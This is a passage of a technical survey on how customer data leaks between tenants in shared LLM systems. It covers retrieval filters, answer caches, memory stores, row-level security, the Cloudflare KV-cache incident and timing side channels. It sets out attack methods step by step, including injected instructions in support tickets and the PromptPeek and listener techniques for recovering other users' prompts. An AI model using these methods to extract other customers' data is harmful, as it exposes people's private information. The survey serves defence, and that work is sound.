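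Their defence, FLOWSEAL, labels private records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares something, whether or not the model identifies a privacy risk. It kept leak rates between 0 and 3.3 percent across eight attacks. The assistant completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9 percent. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FLOWSEAL cut the clean-up attack's leak rate from 34.7 percent to zero.

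So software can catch some disclosures by omission without blocking every action an agent takes after reading a secret. FLOWSEAL still relies on a language model to check whether the proposed output reveals anything in the private records. That model isn't given the outsider's conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate, but there is no mathematical guarantee that its judgement is correct. Shim and colleagues also left prompt injection out of their study, so a company would need a separate defence against it.

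### False content with a correct label

A label records where data came from, so it doesn't show whether the data is true. If the hotel chain's email falsely says that an invoice has been paid, the assistant may repeat this in its summary to finance. The summary goes to a permitted reader at a trusted address, so it meets both conditions of the rule for sending email. The company could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of an outside email.

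Finer labels help only a little. Costa and colleagues also describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have written a value. A policy could then accept new bank details only if nobody but the hotel chain could have written them. This would stop a stranger, but not an attacker who had broken into the hotel chain's real mailbox.

Blocking legitimate data is just as awkward. If the hotel chain really has changed banks, its email is still untrusted, so the check blocks the correct number along with the forged ones. Somebody in finance then has to confirm the number and tell the software to accept it.

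LLMBDA has an explicit "endorse" command for this, so an auditor can find every place where a program raises a value's integrity. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. If finance endorsed a forged account number by mistake, the company might pay a thief, but the endorsement wouldn't give the thief permission to read the contract.

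## How one customer's data reaches another in a pipeline of several models

A provider that serves many companies from one system must track which customer owns each piece of data. If its software loses track, an assistant can show one company's contract to another even if nobody has planted an instruction or stolen a password.

### What counts as cross-tenant leakage

Suppose a rival supplier also sells to the hotel chain and uses the same assistant as the account manager's company. If the account manager asks about the hotel chain's contract and gets the rival's prices, that is cross-tenant leakage, because the assistant has passed data from one of its customers to another.

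Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) defines a "cross-tenant leakage rate" as how often a system wrongly discloses one tenant's information to another, but its tenants are departments of one organisation. If the account manager can read a colleague's salary through the assistant, that is excess access, which the company can often fix by correcting its own permissions. The company can't fix a mix-up with the rival's contract, because that happens on the provider's servers.

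A model can also repeat text it memorised in training. This is cross-tenant leakage only if the provider trained the model on its customers' data. Cross-tenant leakage differs from theft by injection, as in EchoLeak, because it doesn't need an attacker. The person who receives the data may not notice.

An attacker can use prompt injection to cause cross-tenant leakage. Patel (2026), who runs the security-testing company Redfox Cybersecurity, describes a support assistant that summarises tickets from all of a provider's customers. One customer could hide an instruction in a ticket that makes the assistant add another customer's records to the summary.

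### From the question to the logs

A large assistant often uses several models for one request. When the account manager asks whether the hotel chain's contract allows a renewal, an embedding model converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A vector index holds the vectors of all the passages in the customers' files, and search software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A reranker, another model, sorts these passages more carefully by relevance. A router then chooses a language model to write the answer, perhaps a cheap one if the question is easy.

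Afterwards, a summariser condenses the conversation. The software saves useful facts to a long-term memory, the answer to a cache and the whole exchange to logs. Customers can share every one of these components:

| Component | What customers share | How the owner's identity gets lost | What the account manager notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | The model | A vector describes meaning, not ownership | Nothing |
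| Vector index | Storage for passages | Passages have no owner field, or the search ignores it | A real clause, but from the rival's contract |
| Reranker | The model | It scores relevance only | The rival's clause, perhaps ranked first |
| Router | Queues and connections | A reply goes back on the wrong connection | An answer to somebody else's question |
| Main model | Memory on the graphics processors | Old text remains in reused memory | A fluent answer with unfamiliar details |
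| Summariser | The model | It merges passages and drops their sources | A tidy paragraph |
| Long-term memory | A database of saved facts | Code omits the customer's ID when it saves or reads a fact | A fact the assistant seems to remember |
| Answer cache | Stored answers | The software compares questions only | A fast answer |
| Logs | Stored prompts and answers | An engineer copies an entry into every customer's prompt | A stranger's name in an answer, perhaps months later |

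In each case, a logged-in user receives text from the usual provider over an encrypted connection. The account manager's company uses DLP mainly to stop its own secrets from going out, and this text is coming in. Even if the software checked incoming text, it would have no fingerprint of the rival's contract. The rival might have one, but its tools inspect its own network, and the contract never crossed that network because it went from the provider's index to the provider's model. Of the three, only the provider has enough information to recognise the leak.

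### Searches that ignore ownership

CrowdStrike warns that software often drops a document's list of permitted readers when it splits the document into passages, so the owner's identity can be lost before anyone asks a question.

A search engine ranks passages by relevance, which has no necessary connection with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the condition for a safe search. For a user u and a query q, the search should return only

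{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the set of all customers' documents, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance, and P is the access policy. Without the second condition, a search can return one customer's documents to another, but this fault won't appear in a demonstration with only one customer.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested this with three invented tenants that had 100 documents each. In 300 queries, a user from one tenant asked about another's documents. Without a filter, 98 to 100 percent of the queries returned at least one passage the user had no right to read, and with the filter, none did. Ordinary users would come across such passages less often, because these queries were designed to find them.

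The filter also stopped every leak in 90 tests with prompt injections, because it kept other tenants' passages from reaching the model. Without it, 62 or 80 percent of these tests returned another tenant's data, depending on whether the search loop ran on the server or the client.

Telling the model to ignore other customers' passages is a poor substitute for a retrieval filter that excludes them. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen language models against six attacks that extract retrieved text. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Total leakage was close to the product of two factors, roughly how much of the database the attacker's queries reached and how well the attacker's instructions made the model repeat it. A retrieval filter reduces the first factor to zero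 for other customers' documents, so the second no longer matters for them.

The software also needs a trustworthy way to tell which customer is asking. In some products, the user's browser sends the customer's ID along with the question. Patel recommends testing whether a user can log in as one customer and change that ID to another's. If this works, the user can get the other customer's data even though the filter is working correctly. The server should take the customer's ID from the login and ignore any customer ID in the request.

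### Why the filter belongs inside the search

A provider can filter the results after the search or restrict the search itself. Suppose the account manager's company owns 1 percent of the passages in a large shared index, and relevance is unrelated to ownership. If the software finds the ten closest passages and then removes other customers' passages, the company receives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 passages on average. The chance that it receives none is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

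| Passages fetched before filtering | Company's own passages, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Below 0.01% |

So filtering after the search keeps the rival's contract out of the answer, but the assistant will usually fail to find the account manager's own contract. If the filter is part of the search, the database compares the question only with the company's own passages and returns the ten closest.

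Real searches do better than the table suggests, because a question that names the hotel chain favours documents from companies that deal with it. The advantage shrinks if many customers are in the same business and have nearly identical documents.

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect on a database that could filter passages only after retrieving them. Although their software fetched five times as many passages as it needed, the share of the right passages among the top five fell from 100 percent in an index of 100 passages to 0.2 percent in one of 50,000. Each of their four published figures, as a fraction, is exactly 100 divided by the number of passages. Real documents are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the test is better evidence that the loss occurs than of its size.

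Checking permissions added about 19 milliseconds in the main tests, including 14 to contact the login server, while the language model took three to seven seconds to answer.

### Answer caches that compare only questions

Running a language model costs money, so some providers save its answers in a semantic cache. If a new question's vector is close enough to an earlier question's, the cache returns the saved answer without running the main model.

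Suppose an employee of the rival asks, "What are the renewal terms in the hotel chain's contract?" An hour later the account manager asks, "What does the hotel chain's contract say about renewal?" The questions mean the same thing, so a cache that compares only questions returns the rival's terms. A retrieval filter wouldn't help, because the software answers from the cache without running a search.

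Patel points out that ordinary testing can easily miss this leak, because it occurs only when two customers ask similar questions. The remedy is to include the customer's ID in the cache key, the value that the software uses to look up an answer. The provider then pays for more model runs. If 100 customers each ask the same general question once, a shared cache needs one run and separate caches need 100. A provider could still share answers that rely only on public material, such as its own help pages.

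The customer's ID may not be enough for a cache key, which has to reflect what each user may read. PAR Technology's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* gives the example of two restaurant managers who both ask for last week's total sales. The right answer is $84,000 for the owner of two franchises and $9.2 million for the manager of the whole brand. Both can belong to the same tenant in PAR's system, so a cache keyed only on the tenant could give the franchise owner the $9.2 million figure.

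### Memory, copied examples and pooled training data

Many assistants extract facts from conversations and save them. They may keep these in a shared store such as Redis, an in-memory database, with the customer's ID at the start of each record's name. *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure*, a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, explains that only this naming convention separates one customer's records from another's. If any code leaves out the ID, the database returns whatever record has the requested name. The agent may then add another customer's fact to its context window, where it looks like any other remembered fact.

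Engineers can also spread customer data while trying to improve the product. They often put worked examples in a prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like. Real conversations make good examples, so an engineer may search the logs for a case the assistant handled badly, correct the answer and paste the exchange into the instructions that every customer's assistant receives. *Tenancy Leaks Through Few-Shot Examples*, on tianpan.co, argues that this turns the prompt into a shared store of customer data. The model may copy a company name or ticket number from the example when another customer asks a similar question.

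This mechanism is plausible because models are given examples to imitate. The post includes no measurements, so its suggestion that most mature products have this problem is only an impression. Removing names helps, but an unusual workflow can still identify a company. Invented examples are safer but tend to be bland and, according to the post, produce bland answers, so a provider that uses them may have to spend more time writing good ones.

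Leakage is harder to correct when a shared model is fine-tuned on several customers' data, because the information ends up in the model's weights rather than in passages with an owner field that a filter could remove. Patel tests for this leakage by giving the model the beginning of a planted code and checking whether it completes the rest.

Patel suggests training a separate adapter for each customer, a small set of extra weights that the software loads only for that customer. This requires more training runs and storage, and customers no longer benefit from one another's data. Another suggestion is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. It reduces the risk of memorisation but does not eliminate it, and it usually makes the model less accurate.

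### Leaks that companies have confirmed

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other users' conversations, and in some cases the first message of a new one. *AI API security* (2026), by the browser security vendor cside, summarises OpenAI's account. A change to OpenAI's servers cancelled many requests to Redis midway, which triggered a bug in the software that connects to Redis. Data meant for one user then went to another. OpenAI told about 1.2 percent of ChatGPT Plus subscribers that someone else might have seen their name, billing address and the last four digits of their card number.

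That leak came from ordinary connection software, not a language model. A more recent one occurred in a model's own memory, in the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, 155 responses from GLM-5.3 contained data from other customers' requests.

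Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, describe the sequence:

1. Cloudflare set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the machines that process prompts had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts.
2. SGLang did mark such a prompt as rejected and replaced it with a one-token placeholder. A later check looked only at whether the request had finished, so the request continued.
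3. The first machine wrote one page of memory for the placeholder. A second machine, which writes the answer, read all the pages reserved for the full prompt. The others still held text from earlier requests, because such programs save time by overwriting old pages instead of clearing them.
4. The model produced a fluent answer from this material, and the customer received it with status code 200, which means success.

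Cloudflare's tests before launch checked status codes and whether answers were delivered, but not their content. According to Cornelißen, another SGLang user had reported the bug on July 6, more than seven weeks before the launch, but as a cause of nonsense output. Apparently, nobody had recognised that the nonsense could be somebody's data.

Security researcher Gadi Evron reported the leak on September 8. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and soon took the model offline. Cloudflare's public status page mentioned only "increased errors", and the company published the full explanation on October 26. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug deliberately. Digital Matters notes that Cloudflare didn't say in the explanation whether it had contacted the affected customers.

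In the same autumn, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in Containers, its service for running customers' programs, that could expose data left on disk by earlier users. The service isn't specific to AI, but reusing storage without clearing it is an old mistake that providers can also make with KV caches.

On June 5, 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude API reported answers that seemed to belong to other people's prompts. Anthropic's status page described "elevated errors", and cside's article, last updated in August, says the company had not confirmed a leak. The status page's wording doesn't rule one out, since Cloudflare used nearly the same phrase for a real leak. Users' screenshots are also weak evidence, because models sometimes produce irrelevant text even when no customers' data has been mixed up.

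In April 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz deliberately gained access to other customers' private models and data on Hugging Face, a site for hosting AI models. According to tianpan.co, the attack combined a malicious model file with badly configured server software.

None of these cases involved a missing retrieval filter or a shared answer cache. Patel says that in real assessments the company has found every type of flaw it describes, but gives no numbers. There is therefore good evidence that these flaws can leak data, but their frequency in commercial products is unknown.

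### Separate systems for each customer

A provider can give each customer a separate index, cache and memory. A forgotten filter then does much less harm, because the other customers' data isn't in the store. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, reports that Amazon recommends either separate indexes or a shared index filtered by namespace (a named section of the index).

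Copying the whole system for each customer would be expensive. A provider with 200 customers and four models would have to run 800 model copies instead of four, and pay for copies that sit idle at night. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend sharing the models and controlling what enters each context window.

The Cloudflare leak shows a weakness in this advice. Even if the affected customers had used perfect retrieval filters, the serving software would still have mixed their text after it reached the model. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives, but their design doesn't cover text left in memory from one customer to the next. They also exclude side channels such as response times, which can reveal what is in a shared KV cache (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025).

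Cloudflare kept the model shared and enlarged the memory for processing prompts to about twice the size of the longest permitted prompt. SGLang can also compare checksums of the cache from before and after it moves between machines. Cornelißen reports that this check is off by default because it slows the system down, and that it doesn't yet work with every type of model.

### Row-level security

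Customer data in an ordinary database needs a filter too, especially if a language model writes the queries. PAR, which sells software to more than 300 restaurant businesses, first considered telling the model to include the right business ID in every query. It rejected the idea because a model could do this correctly ten thousand times and then omit the ID once. At 5,000 queries a day, that error rate would produce one unfiltered query every two days.

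PAR's software now writes the part of the query that selects the permitted rows, using the verified login. The model receives only the column names of the resulting temporary table and writes the rest. For the account manager's contracts, a query of this type could look like this:

```
WITH my_contracts AS (
    SELECT customer, clause FROM contracts
    WHERE tenant = 'T-17'              -- written by ordinary code
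)
SELECT clause FROM my_contracts        -- written by the model
WHERE customer = 'hotel chain'
```

As long as the model's query uses "my_contracts", it can return only this company's rows, whatever other mistakes it contains. PAR argues that even a completely manipulated model can't refer to tables it hasn't been shown, but that seems too strong. The account that runs the query must be able to read "contracts", because the first part of the query reads it. If a user guessed that name and persuaded the model to write "FROM contracts", the database would return every company's rows unless another control stopped it.

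Row-level security in the database closes this gap. An administrator attaches a rule to the table, and the database applies it to every query from an ordinary account, whether a programmer or a model wrote the query. Even a query for the whole table then returns only the permitted rows.

The administrator has to write and maintain rules for each table, and engineers find it harder to investigate faults that affect several customers. The model also must not be able to change the setting that identifies the current customer. The database itself can have bugs, such as CVE-2024-10976, a flaw in the row-level security of the PostgreSQL database (tianpan.co). Even so, a provider can patch one database more easily than find every query with a missing condition.

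### Permission from everyone in the conversation

These filters check only the permissions of the person asking, but everyone in a shared chat sees the assistant's answer. If the account manager adds the hotel chain's buyer to a conversation and then asks about profit margins, the filter would let the buyer read the answer.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a stricter rule. The system may use a document only if every participant has permission to read it. For a group U, document d is available only if

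P(u, d) = permit for every u in U

Under the same rule, only people who may read all the documents used to fine-tune a model may use that model. Bhatt and colleagues argue that cleaning prompts, filtering outputs and adding privacy protections during training only lower the chance of a leak. Microsoft has built the rule into Copilot Tuning, which lets an organisation fine-tune a model on its own data. In that product, the rule mainly stops people within a company from getting data they aren't allowed to see, but it would also rule out a model trained on several customers' private files.

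The rule makes the assistant less useful as the group grows. If each of five people could read a random 80 percent of the documents, the assistant could use only about 33 percent (0.8⁵) of them for the group. Colleagues usually have similar permissions, so a real team would lose less. To fine-tune a model, the company has to either train only on documents that everyone may read or maintain several models for different groups.

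### Tests with planted records

Developers need to check that customers can't find each other's documents, in addition to the routine check that they can find their own. Patel's method is to create two test customers and give each a document with a long random code that appears nowhere else. A program then logs in as one customer and tries to get the other's code through the chat, search, memory and other features. If the code appears, the provider has proof of a leak.

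Patel's sample program sends 30 requests, trying three questions on five features in both directions. A provider can run it cheaply before every release and stop the release if a code turns up. Testing the answer cache takes more care, because the first customer has to ask a question before the second asks it in different words.

A system can pass this test and still leak data. The sample program looks for the exact code, so it would miss a summary that described the other customer's merger plans without quoting the code. It would also have missed the Cloudflare leak, which affected only prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. To find that leak, Cloudflare would have had to plant a record, send a prompt near the advertised maximum length and read the answer. Such long prompts are slow and expensive to process, so a provider might run this test only when it launches a model or changes its memory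 settings.

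## Timing leaks from caches shared between customers

A KV cache shared between customers can leak one customer's text to another, even if the text never appears in the other customer's answers. The attacker infers what someone else sent by measuring how quickly the provider responds to the attacker's own requests. Security researchers call this a timing side channel because the information leaks through response times rather than the system's output.

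### Why a matching opening gets a faster answer

A KV cache stores intermediate results called keys and values. The model needs the keys and values for all earlier tokens every time it writes a new one, and recomputing them would be very slow. They take up roughly 1 megabyte of memory per token, according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

In nearly all chat models, a token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical, so the software can compute them for the first request and reuse them for the second. This helps most when many requests start with the same long instructions. *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024), a guide for OpenAI's customers, reports that caching reduces delay by up to 80 percent for prompts over 10,000 tokens.

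Caching shortens the wait for the first word of the answer, because the model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything. obormot (2026) measured this in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, using a 619-token prompt on a rented graphics processor (GPU) running vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The first token arrived after about 120 milliseconds if the text was new (a cache miss) and 69 if it was already in the cache (a hit). One simulated customer then kept sending a secret set of instructions while another tried five guesses of nearly equal length. The right guess took 76 milliseconds and the wrong ones took 133 to 136.

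An attacker who can't guess the whole text may be able to guess it piece by piece. Suppose a secret has five positions with 100 plausible choices at each, which makes 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. If the delay confirms one position at a time, the attacker needs at most 5 × 100 = 500 guesses.

This assumes the cache can match a single extra position. vLLM stores results in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only complete blocks, so if all five positions fall in one block, the attacker again faces 10 billion combinations.

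Conventional security tools have nothing to inspect in this attack, because it involves no file, payload or unusual destination. The victim's company sends an ordinary request to its usual provider. The attacker sends other requests from another network, receives answers only to those, and gets the information from a difference of perhaps 50 milliseconds in response time.

### PromptPeek reads the order of the answers

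Wu and colleagues presented an attack called PromptPeek at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It exploits SGLang, the serving program in the Cloudflare leak, which by default moved the requests with the longest cached opening to the front of the queue. The attacker can therefore look at the order in which answers arrive instead of timing them precisely:

1. A language model on the attacker's computer suggests likely next tokens for the part of the prompt already known.
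2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that end in a very unlikely token, then one request for each suggestion, then more dummies. Each request asks for a one-token answer.
3. The first dummies keep the GPU busy, so the other requests have to queue. They also put their own text in the cache, so the later dummies match the cache for exactly as many tokens as a right guess does.
4. SGLang moves the right guess ahead of the wrong ones. Its answer arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the wrong guesses come last.
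5. The attacker adds the confirmed token to the known part and starts again.

On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, PromptPeek succeeded for 99 percent of prompts when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input, and for 98 percent when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template. When the attacker had no background knowledge, it succeeded for 95 percent and recovered 81 percent of the text on average. The success rates include partial recoveries.

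The attack took fewer requests when the attacker knew the prompt's template. Filling in the gender, age, weight and height in one health prompt took only 60 requests, although fill-in-the-blank prompts took about 3,100 on average. Unusual words were much harder to recover. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. Wu and colleagues did not count dummy requests in these figures, so the real totals are higher.

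The researchers ran everything on one GPU of their own. With more than 200 simulated users, together sending less than one request a second, the attack recovered less text because new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. A public cloud adds another obstacle, since the attacker's guess may go to a different machine from the victim's prompt.

### An audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent. The researchers collected 250 response times for these matching prompts and 250 for new ones. If the accounts didn't share a cache, the two sets of times should have looked alike. The significance threshold was one in 100 million, so a false alarm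 was very unlikely.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of these, customers in different organisations shared a cache. The seven included Microsoft Azure, Perplexity and OpenAI, though at OpenAI this applied only to an embedding model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes.

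The audit is good evidence that caches were shared, but not that anyone could have stolen a prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts and failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because sending a guess puts it in the cache, so the second attempt may be fast whether or not another customer ever sent the same text.

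### Who shares a cache now

Large providers now usually limit cache sharing to one customer. OpenAI says it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations, and Google Cloud says its caches for Claude models belong to a single customer project. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes commercial caches as limited to an organisation, a workspace or an account, based on provider documentation checked in October 2026. But vLLM, SGLang and several other open-source serving programs let everyone on the server share a cache unless the operator changes the settings, according to obormot.

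An account is often the wrong boundary for a cache. Suppose the provider of the account manager's assistant buys its language model from OpenAI through one account. OpenAI then treats all the assistant's tenants, including the rival supplier, as one organisation. The cache limit protects the assistant's provider from OpenAI's other customers, but it doesn't protect the tenants from one another. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found commercial services that merge their customers' identities in this way.

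### When the signal is hard to read

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing signal in September on a live vLLM server with real users. The usual gap between cache hits and misses was 0.78 times the normal spread of response times. This ratio fell to 0.21 when two programs added a steady stream of other requests. Adding more programs made no detectable further difference.

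Another measure is the chance that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, where 50 percent means the timing is useless. It was 65 percent without the added load. It fell to a low of 53 percent when the added requests overlapped with about 61 percent of the measurement, but rose to 57 percent when they overlapped with nearly all of it. Abu Bakar doesn't regard load as a defence. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

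The attacker could try to average out the noise by repeating the test. In paired tests, the cached request was faster 79 percent of the time without the added load and 63 percent with two programs running. Taking the majority result of nine independent pairs would raise these figures to about 98 and 80 percent. But the attacker's own guesses fill the cache, so independent repeats are hard to get.

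The size of the timing gap also depends on the prompt, the model and the hardware. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, because a hit then saves more work. It was negligible with a model of half a billion parameters. It was also smaller on an H100 GPU than on the older A100, because the faster chip processes uncached text more quickly. Gu and colleagues likewise found that detection became less reliable for prompts below about 1,000 tokens, but they saw no clear effect of model size at one commercial provider. That provider may run its larger models on more hardware, which would shrink the gap.

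A short question to a small model on a busy server is therefore fairly safe. An attacker is more likely to succeed against an agent's long instructions to a large model when traffic is low, such as overnight.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each customer. A cache salt has the same effect. It is a value unique to each customer that the software mixes into the key for looking up stored results. Identical text from two customers then gets different keys, so neither can hit the other's entries. vLLM supports salts, but the operator has to supply them.

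Giving each customer a separate cache prevents customers from reusing one another's cached computation. How much that matters depends on how similar their prompts are. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined three datasets in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* and found that reuse between users ranged from 9 to 63 percent.

Their system, SafeKV, keeps new text private until software has checked it for sensitive data. The software applies pattern rules first, then a small language model, then a larger one for doubtful cases. This check is close to what DLP does and has a similar weakness. The hotel chain's renewal terms contain no card number or home address, so the software might clear them for sharing.

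CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer created each cache entry. When a different customer first hits an entry, the software allows the hit, flags the entry and cuts later hits short.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening, to detect guessing. The first continuation gets a normal response. A second in quick succession triggers a delay, so that cache hits arrive as late as all but the slowest misses. The GPU still reuses the cached work, and only the delivery of the answer is delayed.

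| Defence | What it guarantees | Measured slowdown | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches or salts | No hits between customers | First token 2–39% later (Chu and colleagues) or 44–46% later (Yan and Zhang) | Users who share an account or a salt |
| SafeKV | No sharing of text it classifies as sensitive | Up to 41% less added delay than with separate caches | Text it wrongly clears |
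| CacheSolidarity | Shorter hits once it has flagged an entry | Up to 30% less delay than with separate caches | The first hit, and the flags themselves |
| Mirage | A limit on what each delayed guess reveals, under stated assumptions | 150 ms normally, 418 ms during an attack | The first guess, and a small remaining difference |
| Random delay | Nothing; it only adds noise | 0.15–4.9 seconds per response for good protection | Anything the attacker can average out |

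The slowdown from separate caches varies because the teams used different models and prompts. Chu and colleagues got the 39 percent figure with a 70-billion-parameter model, and no more than 9 percent with a 13-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang measured their 44–46 percent with a 14-billion-parameter model, and saw several-fold increases with a much smaller one at higher loads. A provider would have to test salts on its own traffic to know how large the slowdown would be.

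Mirage has the most formal guarantee. Let δ be the total variation distance between the response-time distributions of delayed hits and delayed misses. Whatever method an attacker uses to analyse a single delayed response, their rate of correctly reporting a hit can exceed their false alarm rate by at most δ. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from one statistical test, but a better test might find a larger difference. The guarantee assumes that all the guesses count towards the same opening.

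In their experiments, an attack that had recovered up to 92 percent of the targeted tokens recovered at most 0.2 percent with Mirage on. This is a strong result against attackers who need many guesses. Mirage doesn't help against an attacker who only wants to confirm a single good guess, as in obormot's test, because it doesn't protect against the first guess. It keeps a separate count for each logged-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts would presumably get ten unprotected guesses.

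### Why hiding the attacker's own delay is not enough

In November 2026, Sun and Xiao showed that delaying the response to a successful guess leaves another signal. Serving programs work through the queue in steps, each with a maximum number of tokens. A cache hit skips some of the work, so every request behind it is processed sooner, even if the program delays the response to the hit itself.

On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a cache hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker can exploit this by sending short requests, called listeners, just before and after the guess. Each listener asks for a one-token answer and contains new text, so it never hits the cache. Answers from the same step arrive together, which lets the attacker count the steps and work out whether the guess skipped any work.

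Sun and Xiao measured success as an "advantage":

advantage = P(says "cached" | cached) − P(says "cached" | not cached)

The advantage is 0 for an attacker who is only guessing and 1 for one who is always right. The researchers replayed real traffic at up to half of the server's capacity and tested secrets of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. With the newer signal, a single guess gave an advantage of at least 0.98. The older signal, the response time of the guess, gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for the 1,024-token secret at a quarter and half of capacity. Load of the kind Abu Bakar studied can therefore hide the older signal without hiding the newer one. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage from the newer signal fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, largely because other traffic had pushed the secret out of the cache.

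Perfectly disguising the guess did not affect the listeners. Random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time shift before the attacker's advantage fell to 0.1. CacheSolidarity's flags created a new signal, which the attacker could read with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but their argument should apply to it. Mirage deliberately lets the GPU keep running at full speed while it holds back the suspicious answer, so requests queued behind a cache hit would still finish early. Yan and Zhang's proof covers the response to the guess but not the responses to unrelated requests sent alongside it.

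There is also a general limit. Suppose a defence keeps the advantage below ε, and k other accounts have sent the same text. Sun and Xiao prove that, under certain conditions, a customer's expected gain from sharing that text is at most

R × k × ε

where R is the range of possible gains. With ε = 0.01, ten other accounts and a range of one second, sharing can save the customer at most 0.1 seconds on average. If ε is zero, the customer saves nothing, and only the provider can benefit from the skipped work. A customer who gets faster answers because of other people's prompts can, in principle, learn something about those prompts.

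Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users that must be kept apart. The assistant's provider knows which tenant each request comes from, so it should pass a different salt for each tenant to the model's host. If the host accepts such salts, this would close the gap left by a single OpenAI account.

### How serious this is beside a retrieval error

A search that ignores ownership is a more urgent problem than a timing leak, because it can give the account manager a readable clause from the rival's contract even when nobody is attacking. A timing attack only confirms a guess, and the guess has to match the victim's prompt exactly from the first token. Retrieved clauses usually come after the user's question, so the attacker would have to reproduce the question as well. The text also has to still be in the cache. Sun and Xiao report that it stays there for about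 five minutes to 24 hours after use, depending on the provider.

Even with a reliable test, many positive results can be false when few of the guessed texts are in the cache. Sun and Xiao's attack had a false alarm rate below 0.61 percent. If one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, a positive result is right at least 62 percent of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, a positive result could be right as little as 14 percent of the time.

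The risk is greater when there are few candidates and confirming or ruling one out is valuable. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, the attacker knew when the victim would ask a question and had to identify which of four passages the victim's assistant had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97 percent of the time when the server was idle and 85 percent of the time when it was at half capacity. That accuracy could be useful to a rival who knew that the account manager was choosing among four standard contracts.

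Sun and Xiao's attack doesn't reconstruct unknown text, and they didn't try it on a commercial service. PromptPeek does reconstruct text, but only in a laboratory so far. The audit used the researchers' own prompts. The evidence for retrieval and serving errors is stronger because Cloudflare's customers received other people's data.

A timing leak would be harder to discover, though. A customer who sees a stranger's contract can report it, while a successful timing attack leaves only some short requests in the provider's logs. Providers should fix their retrieval filters first, but they shouldn't wait for a reported theft before adding salts.
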